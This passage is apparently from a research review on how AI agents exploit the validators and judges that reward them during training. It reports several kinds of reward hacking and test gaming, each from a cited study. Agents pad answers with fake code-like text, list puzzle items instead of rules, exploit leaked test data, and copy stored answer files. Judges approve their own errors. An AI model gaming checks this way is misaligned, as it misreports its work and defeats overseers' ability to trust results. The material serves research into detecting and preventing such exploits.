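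A more promising approach would be to have peers inspect the account separately, report whether the duplicate charge was refunded, and then score their reports with peer prediction. This would reward informative inspection, but only if the peers opened the account and didn't all rely on the agent's last message. Qiu and colleagues did not test this approach.

Peer prediction scores are relative, like a reward model's, so they can't establish that any answer is correct. If every agent failed to issue the refund, GRPO would reinforce the attempts that best predicted the others. Qiu and colleagues suggest converting many comparisons into chess-style ratings, but these would also only compare models with one another.

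### Looking for a shared source

Robertson and Koyejo use a simpler measure than a change in probability. A language model, which they call the critic, reads two responses and decides whether they come from the same source, such as the same news article. The score is:

share of same-source pairs identified + share of different-source pairs identified − 1

If the critic recognises 90% of the first kind and 80% of the second, the score is 0.7. Guessing scores about 0.

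The critic was tested on translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers, some of them deliberately misleading or lazy. On nine of ten datasets, it separated faithful work from bad work with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77. The same model scored lower on eight of those nine when used as a judge with access to the source. On scientific reviews, the critic's AUROC was only 0.54, close to chance.

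The researchers then added meaningless patterns, such as changes in letter case, to summaries of Reddit posts. The critic's score stayed above 0.70, while the judge's ranged from 0.54 to 0.67.

Robertson and Koyejo say their method measures information shared with peers, not correctness, and the examples show the difference. The critic gave news summaries containing an invented conspiracy theory an average of 0.62, close to the 0.64 for summaries written by people. Scientific reviews that misreported a paper's results scored 0.89, compared with 0.90 for faithful ones. A misleading review can still contain plenty of details that identify the paper.

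### One worker, run repeatedly

Robertson's 2026 mechanism removes the peers. One worker, such as a language model, attempts the same task several times, and a critic decides which answers count as the same. The procedure has four steps:

1. The worker answers a task, and the system keeps this answer for comparison.
2. The worker repeats the same task until an answer matches the first. Call the number of repeats *a*.
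3. The worker attempts newly drawn tasks until an answer matches the first. Call the number of attempts *b*.
4. The system pays (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*b* − 1)) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*a* − 1)), where a sum is zero if its count is 1.

| Worker's behaviour | Repeats of the same task (*a*) | Attempts at new tasks (*b*) | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answer, specific to the task | 1 | 5 | 2.08 |
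| Erratic answers | 3 | 2 | −0.50 |
| Same answer to every task | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The worker and critic receive the same payment, which on average equals the mutual information between the task and the worker's answer as the critic groups it. Robertson proves that an honest worker and the best critic for that worker earn the highest possible payment and form an equilibrium. A critic that treats too many different answers as the same loses information and lowers the payment for both. The proofs are checked in Lean, but the paper reports no experiments.

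The number of runs has to vary. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* that no fixed number of samples can give an estimate of this kind of mutual information that is always right on average. They also show that for two participants who give yes-or-no reports, a different measure, based on a determinant, works with as few as four questions. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies a determinant-based score to language models and proves that honesty is each model's best strategy whatever the others do.

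Robertson's mechanism avoids collusion between peers, but it rewards an agent that makes the same mistake every time. An agent that added one to the correct answer of every sum would score as high as one that made no mistakes, because its answers would reveal as much about the task. An agent could also score well by repeating the order number, which identifies the task perfectly. Robertson's proof rules this out by assuming that the agent can only alter or blur its original answer, but a language model has read the task and could copy details from it.

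The worker must also stay the same throughout a measurement, with no memory of earlier runs, so training would have to pause until the measurement finished. If the critic sorts answers into ten groups, the mechanism needs up to 21 runs on average, though a single measurement may need many more.

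## What happens when an agent is trained against its validator

A validator that is accurate on a fixed sample of attempts can become unreliable once an agent trains against it. Experiments show how far its accuracy can fall and which mistakes the agent is likely to exploit first.

### A score that rises, then falls

Researchers had often noticed this problem before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then trained a policy on a smaller model's scores and treated the large model's scores as the measure of true quality.

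The smaller model's scores kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization. This formula fitted the true score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true score, and d is how far the policy's outputs have moved from its initial outputs, measured as the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions). α sets the early improvement, and β sets how soon it reverses.

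With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5 and falls to zero when d reaches 12.2. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and lowering β to 0.3 in this example moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises it to 3.1.

Gao and colleagues found what they call weak evidence for judging a reward model on a fixed sample. Reward models with similar error on held-out comparisons tended to perform about equally well when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, whether that error rate came from more parameters or more data. They also found that penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point worked much like stopping training early.

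Random error alone would not normally make the true score fall. Suppose the reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. True quality then rises by half as much as the reward. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data, the policy may keep lengthening its answers after extra length stops helping.

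Pass/fail rewards behave similarly. Training can tolerate random errors but amplifies those with a pattern, as the earlier example of false refund claims showed. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies how false positives and false negatives affect training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that some reward noise is tolerable, but notes that the errors of model-based validators are neither uniform nor independent.

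*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula from the 2022 result also fitted methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) extends that result by treating the amount of preference data and the distance the policy moves as separate limits.

### Judges that accept more while accuracy stays flat

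In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested current training methods on grade-school mathematics problems. The study used GRPO to train small Qwen policies against judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Nobody planted any flaws. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that solved 61% of held-out problems before this training.

| Source of reward | Judge's AUROC at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Problems solved after 150 steps |
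|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 22% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81 | 36% | 78% | 59% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 | 55% | 99% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 54% | 91% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 56% | 98% | 43% |
| Correct answers | – | – | – | 65% |

Every judge became much worse at rejecting this policy's wrong answers. The version trained on correct answers gained 5.4 percentage points in accuracy in a larger test, so the policy could improve with a better reward. A smaller policy with 0.5 billion parameters didn't improve detectably even with correct answers, so its flat results under the judges are less informative.

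The fooled judges usually accepted fluent solutions that contained a mistake. In one solution, every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

These results partly support measuring judges before training. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges with a higher starting AUROC tended to end up less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69. But three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters started with similar AUROCs on the smaller policy's work, between 0.83 and 0.89, and after 100 training steps accepted between 47% and 89% of its wrong answers.

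In the two comparisons that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage in ability over the policy was fooled sooner. Some researchers expect the opposite. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of this advantage from that of the judge's own quality, and almost all the judges were at least as large as the policy.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Any sample of a model's work commonly includes fluent mistakes, so an accuracy test can measure how often a judge accepts them. Some judges also accept responses that almost never appear in those samples, such as stray symbols or a bare assertion that the answer is correct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether developers could predict which of these flaws in a judge a policy would exploit.

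Their prediction uses exposure:

exposure = propensity × false positive rate

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's attempts that show the flaw. The false positive rate here is the share of those flawed attempts that the judge accepts.

Suppose a policy makes 256 attempts at each training step. If 3% have flaw A and the judge accepts 61% of those, about 4.7 flawed attempts per step earn a reward. If 0.8% have flaw B and the judge accepts 90% of those, about 1.8 do. The judge is worse at catching flaw B, but more than twice as many attempts with flaw A earn a reward, so Lyu and colleagues would expect the policy to exploit flaw A first.

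The experiment used mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy. The judges compared each response with the correct answer. A separate program also checked the answers, but its results never affected the reward.

By itself, the policy produced the 14 kinds of flawed response only 19 times in 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore added examples to its fine-tuning data, with each kind making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the data. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy so that each kind appeared at all three levels.

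Before training, the researchers measured each judge's false positive rates on 471 problems and sampled each policy 4,000 times to measure its propensities. They then did 36 main runs of 300 steps each, using seven judges. They counted a flaw as exploited if the share of test responses that were wrong, showed the flaw and still passed the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

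Policies exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 runs. The table compares what each measurement would have predicted. The AUROC column shows how well each measurement separated the flaws that policies exploited from those they didn't. It covers 24 runs with four of the judges.

| Measured before training | First flaw exploited had the highest value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
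| False positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | – | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first flaw the policy exploited had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false positive rate. The false positive rate still predicted well whether a policy would exploit a flaw at all. Much of the benefit therefore comes from testing the judge on specific flaws instead of on ordinary work.

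A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 0.979 accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 0.933 accuracy in only one run of three. Developers had made the more accurate judge by fine-tuning the other. The fine-tuned judge accepted one of the flawed responses on 63% of problems and another on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

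The accuracy test used 1,000 of the policy's own responses, half of them wrong. Flawed responses were so rare that a sample of this size would probably have contained none. Two other judges had nearly identical accuracy, 0.985 and 0.987. No policy exploited the first judge in six runs, but policies exploited the second in both runs of a follow-up experiment.

This helps reconcile the two studies. Wang's judges mostly failed on ordinary mistakes, and their starting scores reflected those failures. Lyu and colleagues' judges failed on responses that almost never appeared in the accuracy test.

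Exposure also helped to predict when exploitation would begin. A policy usually began exploiting a flaw after the flaw had produced several hundred rewards, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. The researchers' formula predicts that exploitation of flaw A would begin at about step 57. Flaw B's exposure is just below 1.92 rewarded failures per step, the lowest level at which any policy exploited a flaw in the main runs.

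### Why only hard tasks were affected

Lyu and colleagues gave the original policy eight attempts at each problem. They classed problems it solved once or twice as hard and those it solved five to seven times as easy. They then ran 12 pairs of training runs, with one run in each pair on hard problems, the other on easy ones, and everything else the same. The policy exploited a flaw only on the hard problems in seven pairs, and only on the easy problems in none.

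GRPO's scoring explains much of the difference. In a group of eight attempts, the advantage of an accepted attempt is:

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

Here, q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts only the flawed attempt, q is 1/8 and the advantage is about 2.47. If it also accepts five others, q is 6/8 and the advantage is about 0.54. The same false positive therefore pushes the policy more than four times as hard when nothing else in the group passes. (The formula uses the sample standard deviation, so the first figure is slightly below the 2.6 that the population standard deviation gives.)

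In the actual runs, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of early attempts at hard problems and 64% of those at easy ones, so an accepted flaw was worth about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems.

For training to reinforce a flaw, attempts with that flaw must also pass more often than the policy's other attempts. The judge accepts flaw A 61% of the time, which is well above the average for attempts at hard problems. On easy problems, 61% is slightly below average, so training on them would make the flaw rarer. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for this, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

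The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. But the arithmetic applies to any task where an agent rarely succeeds.

### Blocking one flaw at a time

Developers who know about a flaw can write a rule to reject it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule blocking one flaw. In two of them, they blocked the flaw with the highest false positive rate, which did not change which flaw the policy exploited. In the other two, they blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first, and it exploited a different one only 10 to 20 steps later than in the original runs.

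Exposure predicted which flaw the policy exploited first in three of the four runs, while the false positive rate predicted it in none. In the fourth run, exposure predicted a flaw that gave the policy almost no advantage, because the judge accepted 30% of responses with that flaw and 26% of the policy's responses overall.

In six further runs, the researchers added only two flaws to the fine-tuning data, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of it. In all six, exposure predicted which flaw the agent exploited first. In four of the runs, that flaw had the lower false positive rate of the two, and in three of those four the other flaw later replaced it. Once most outputs in a group had the first flaw, they no longer scored above the group's average, but outputs with a flaw that the judge accepted more often still did. Exposure at the start therefore doesn't predict which flaw the agent will be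 exploiting at the end of a long run.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers introduced the policy's flaws themselves. In the main runs, flawed responses made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, and the policy did not exploit the validator in three control runs without them. The results show which existing flaws a small policy amplifies on short mathematics answers, but not how often a capable agent would discover new ones.

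Some newer judges also resist these flaws. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each tested response on at most 1.5% of problems, so the researchers didn't train against it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was just as unlikely to accept almost all of them, but it accepted one on about 85% of problems.

The method needs few enough samples to try on agents. It sampled the policy 4,000 times, which is about 5% of the number of responses in one training run. Developers could measure how often the refund agent falsely claims to have issued a refund, and how often the judge accepts that claim.

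### A hybrid check that failed during training

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, gives agents tasks on a simulated phone with apps such as email, messages and shopping. People specify the actions needed to complete each task. The validator combines exact rules with a learned judge. It ignores actions that only read information and compares those that change something with the specification.

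Rules check exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and whether actions happened in a valid order and at the right time. A language model compares flexible details, such as the wording of the reply. The attempt passes only if every required action matches.

This validator agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, compared with 72% for the same language model when it judged whole attempts without the rules. The published figures imply that the validator wrongly accepted fewer than 1% of failed attempts, while the model alone wrongly accepted about a third.

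An earlier version nevertheless failed when Froger and colleagues used it as a reward. The problem appeared in search tasks, where the only action to check is the agent's final message. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated text that looked like code but contained no useful answer, and the language model accepted it.

This happened in search tasks, where the rules offered the least protection because almost everything depends on the model's reading of one piece of text. In a task with several required actions, the agent still has to choose the right recipient, file or calendar entry.

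The researchers added a check on the message's style to every task, and report that it stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking. They give no figures for training before or after this change, and an agent that is more capable or trained for longer might find another kind of text that passes.

The 98% figure doesn't show whether an accuracy test would have caught the problem. It appears to describe the repaired validator, and the 450 attempts came from agents that hadn't trained against it.

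### An external check that omits part of the task

A fixed rule works the same way on strange text, but it may not require everything the developer wants, as the gaps in SWE-bench's tests showed.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of what an agent learns from such a gap. A model reads descriptions of trains and must find a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains carrying a red car". The original check applies the model's answer to the same trains and tests whether each gets the right label. A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding a rule.

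The repaired check renames the trains and cars before it applies the answer, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of names fails.

The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the repaired check. The maximum reward was 10. The first model's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, its reward kept rising while its score on the repaired check levelled off, and by the end the two scores were about 3.5 points apart. For the second model, the gap stayed near zero.

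This is strong evidence that the check caused the behaviour, because the two runs differed only in the check. However, each check was tested in only one run, on one kind of puzzle.

Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to models that other organisations had trained, without training them further. GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed the original check but failed the repaired one, GPT-5 gave four, and the GPT-4 models gave none. GPT-5 mini gave no such answers at low reasoning effort and more than 80 at high effort.

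The researchers link these answers to reinforcement learning with automatic checks. This link is less certain, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo models trained this way gave no such answers. However, a version of the larger Olmo model with more of this training gave 13 such answers, which fits their explanation.

Difficulty mattered here too, as the tested models gave 40 of these answers on the easier half of the puzzles and 458 on the harder half. When a real rule is hard to find, a list of names may be the only answer a model can give that gets any reward.

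### Agents that pursue a score without training

An agent can exploit a validator even if its weights don't change, as long as it can retry a task and see the score each time. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in true quality when they left the policy unchanged and picked the highest-scoring answer from many.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on three kinds of machine learning task. Each agent wrote a program to make predictions, scored it on a public test set and revised it until time ran out. The researchers had planted a shortcut that raised the public score but didn't help on a hidden test set. In one kind of task, the same people or devices appeared in both the training and public test data, so a program could look up their earlier results instead of learning a general pattern.

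On average, 57.1% of runs counted as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading because it recorded no experiments in more than half its runs. Among the runs with recorded experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

Asking the agents to avoid invalid shortcuts lowered the average rate only slightly, from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.

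Two language models, given the hidden test scores, judged which runs counted as reward hacking. A third model from an unrelated company gave a similar overall rate, 59.5%. The label is debatable in the runs without the warning, where the agents had been told only to optimise the public score. Looking up a returning customer's history is sensible if the finished program will serve the same customers. The 54.0% rate in the runs with the warning is therefore better evidence of misconduct.

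BaitBench shows that capable agents already produce such attempts often. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, the agents' propensity is high before training starts. A check that uses only the public test set would accept most of these attempts. BaitBench doesn't show what the agents would learn if the public score were their training reward.

### When an optimiser rewrites the instructions

Some companies improve an agent by changing its written instructions instead of its weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such a system on contracts, legal compliance and code quality. One language model rewrites an agent's instructions, and the system keeps versions that score higher.

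In the code-quality work, Wahi adjusted a judge's instructions until its scores exactly matched the reference scores for 80% of 15 code directories. With the same instructions, its scores matched for 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set included those 15 and their scores did not change, the judge matched the reference for only about 41% of the other 39.

Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, but a language model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. Some of the judge's apparent errors on those 39 may therefore be scores that the engineers would have agreed with.

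Rewriting the judge's criteria four times brought no overall improvement. Requiring the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring, with the criteria unchanged, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

The optimiser also found ways to raise scores without improving the work. In one case, it instructed the agent to use terms that the judge favoured. The pass rate for the agent's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems in the documents. In another case, a mislabelled example led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules.

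The clearest failure came from poor isolation. Agents working on contracts found saved files containing the expected answers and copied them, which gave them a perfect score on 47 tasks. Without access to the files, they scored 68.1%. Wahi noticed the copying because one task contained a mistake that made it impossible to pass honestly. The system now deliberately includes impossible tasks, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

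It also applies fixed checks that a language model can't overrule. They limit how much each revision can change, reject instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the agent's output still has the required format. A language model then reviews the revision, and the system retests it on the tasks. Over about 50 rounds, the safeguards were triggered 13 times. In six of those cases, the reviewing model had approved a revision that made results worse, once cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

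These are one engineer's observations from a private system, mostly with fewer than 20 tasks per test and one run per result. They are useful examples of how such systems fail, but weak evidence of how often they do.

### What each validator leaves open

| Validator | What the agent can exploit | Patch | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned judge | Responses that the judge wrongly accepts | Measure exposure, block known flaws or retrain the judge | Flaws that nobody has tested |
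| Hybrid check | Parts that only the model checks | Add fixed rules for those parts | Wrong answers that satisfy the new rules |
| External check | Requirements that the check omits | Vary the task's details or add tests | Omissions that nobody has noticed |
| Peer agents | Peers' willingness to accept each other's work | Reward peers for finding faults | Drift into mutual approval, and mistakes that all the peers share |

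Retraining a judge on the policy's latest attempts can fix flaws that developers haven't identified, as long as the new labels are right. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, training a new reward model at each of *k* equal stages would add β*d* log *k* to the true score. With the earlier values of α = 1, β = 0.4 and *d* = 4.5, four stages would raise the gain from 1.8 to about 4.3. The researchers didn't test this, and the formula assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first.

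A peer agent can also help make up for a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one agent proposes a solution, a second criticises it and the first replies before the judge decides. The paper reports that this reduced reward hacking. The criticism gives the judge possible faults to examine, though the judge must still recognise which criticisms are right.

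*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) notes that using a group of reward models reduces overoptimization but doesn't remove it, partly because the models share errors. It also describes harm from false negatives. If a judge rejects a certain kind of correct answer, the policy can learn to refuse questions that call for such answers, even when it could answer them correctly, and adding judges that make the same error doesn't prevent this.

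In most of these studies, researchers found the problem through a second measure separate from the reward, such as Lyu and colleagues' answer checker or Prasad and colleagues' hidden test set. Developers who train on a judge's scores therefore still need external checks to tell whether the agent is improving. They should keep at least some of those checks out of the reward, because the agent can learn to exploit any check that affects the reward.

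## Does the validator make the same mistakes as the agent?

Developers who can't afford enough external checks often add another model as a second checker. The second checker helps less if it misses the same failures as the first.

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of failed attempts, and an attempt earns a reward only if both accept it. If their misses are independent, 4% of failed attempts earn a reward (0.2 × 0.2). If the second checker misses 60% of the failed attempts that the first one missed, 12% earn a reward (0.2 × 0.6). That is three times as many, although each checker still misses 20% overall.

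Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

share of failures that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' false positive rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 20%, the result is 4% + 16% × ρ, so the 12% in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1, the result is 20%, the same as with one checker.

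Even with a single validator, it matters whether its mistakes are independent of the agent's. A judge that accepts 20% of other agents' failures may accept a much larger share of this agent's if both misread the refund policy in the same way. For training, the important figure is the judge's false positive rate on this agent's failures.

### Models accept more of their own errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested whether validators make the same mistakes as the models they check. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged all 20,394 wrong answers, including its own, which gave 122,364 judgments. Each judgment was made in a fresh conversation, and the judging model wasn't told which model had written the answer.

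Some models are more lenient judges than others, and some make more convincing mistakes. The researchers adjusted for both and reported the remaining difference as an odds ratio. The odds of acceptance are the number of answers accepted divided by the number rejected. If a model accepts half of the wrong answers written by others, its odds are 1. An odds ratio of 3 then means its odds of accepting comparable wrong answers of its own are 3, so it accepts 75% of them.

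| Judge | Odds ratio for its own errors | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 50% of others' |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 90% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 84% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 76% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 70% |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 70% |

The figures in the last column are illustrative and were calculated from the odds ratios. All six models favoured their own errors, and each result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

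A model might favour all its own answers, right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average, the models' preference for their own work was 7 percentage points stronger when the answer was wrong. This gap varied widely between models, from 26 points for Gemma-4 to close to zero for MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio. MedGemma may therefore favour its own answers whether or not they are correct.

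Another test suggests why the errors recur. The researchers hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again. The new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases, and was correct in only about 8%. So a judge that works out its own answer before reading the agent's can still approve the agent's mistake.

Models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on a task they found hard. In a smaller comparison, models accepted fewer errors about everyday images than about medical ones. The experiment shows that shared errors can be severe, but not how often a capable agent would approve its own failed refund.

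### Different models often choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models in pairs. They counted how often both models in a pair chose the same wrong option on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
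| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The often-quoted 60% therefore comes from the smaller set. In both sets, models from the same company agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even when from different companies.

These figures measure how often models give the same wrong answer, not how often one model approves another's wrong answer. Two models might both calculate a refund of $45 instead of $40, yet one could spot the error when it reads the other's working. A model might also approve a wrong answer that it would never have given.

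If a judge answers the question itself and accepts only answers that match, how well it judges depends on how well it answers. Kim and colleagues simulated such judges and found that they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge rejects the right answer when its own is wrong. An agent that became more accurate than such a judge would lose rewards when it correctly answered questions the judge got wrong.

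Shared wrong answers also weaken voting, which is why Co-RL pairs models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

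Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how much independent information a panel provides:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here, k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

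All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, so a developer who rewards only unanimously accepted work would still reward some failures. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings, because people disagree about many of the sentences and the judges were marked against the majority view of 100 people. Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

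### Judges that favour related models

Developers often train an agent on a stronger model's answers before reinforcement learning. If the stronger model then judges the agent's work, it is assessing work that resembles its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting bias in *Preference Leakage*.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers, and the three large models then judged the students' responses in pairs. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student 60% of the time, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student 40% of the time. GPT-4o's rate is 20% higher than the two judges' average of 50%. The preference leakage score is the average of this percentage and the equivalent one for Gemini and its own student.

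The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers, using student models trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers.

| Relation between the judge and the source of the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The source was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
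| Same company, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The bias was small or absent when GPT-4o and Llama judged each other's students, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7%, depending on the student model. It was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, so a judge of market reports is probably more prone to this bias than a judge of refunds.

The score shows that judges prefer their own students more than other judges do, but it doesn't compare those preferences with correct answers, so some of them may be right. It is weaker evidence than *Verification Mirage* that validators accept failed work, because every accepted answer in that paper was wrong.

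### Does a judge from another family help?

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers a judge accepted. If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of the ones the judge accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

Validation helped most when the judge and solver came from different model families and least when a model checked itself. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. In two Qwen families, post-training that included GRPO made models worse at rejecting their own errors but better at checking answers from other families. An agent could therefore get worse at judging its own work as it improves at the task.

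Shared errors may be only part of the explanation. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, so they may already have corrected the mistakes that a second check would find.

Gorbett and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They gave 15 models from five families the same false claims and measured how often pairs of models accepted the same one. To compare families, they used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

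| Type of probe | Pair of models | Correlation of errors | False claims both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but barely changed how many false claims passed both models. The formula shows why. If two checkers each miss 20% of failures, cutting the correlation from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the share that passes both from 12% to 10.4%. Keeping the correlation at 0.5 but cutting each checker's miss rate to 15% lowers it to 8.6%. A more independent checker can therefore be a bad choice if it is less accurate.

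Lu and colleagues had one model judge another's answer, so they tested whether the judge shares the solver's mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge claims that neither had written, which is closer to adding a second judge. Together, the studies support choosing a judge from a different model family than the agent's, provided it is accurate enough. They give little reason to expect much from a second judge merely because it comes from a third family.

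Models from different companies may also not be independent. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. Independent models can also become less independent by repeatedly checking each other, as the next section discusses.

Developers can find some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "the agent refunded the duplicate charge" and "the agent did not refund the duplicate charge". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written verdicts, depending on the dataset. It misses errors where both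 models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

### Does hiding the author help?

In *Verification Mirage*, models favoured their own errors even though the prompt did not identify the author. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate the same actions in a fresh conversation and as a follow-up to their own earlier turn. Models tended to rate an action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier output, but telling them they had written it had little effect.

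When a model rated software repairs in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code appeared in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in one turn. Moving the review to a fresh conversation is an easy improvement, but it removes only the bias added by the conversation's layout.

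A judge may also recognise its own style. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models choose between their own answer and another model's on reading-comprehension questions. Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it, and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong.

A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. When the judge rewrote the rival answer in its own style, its preference for its own wrong answers grew. With no difference in style to go by, it chose the answer it agreed with, so hiding the author can't correct a false belief that the agent and the judge share.

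*Preference Leakage* supports the same conclusion. Its judges favoured their own student models' responses even though they could not reliably recognise them. Rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the bias score from 17.5% to 9.0% for one pair of judges, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for another.

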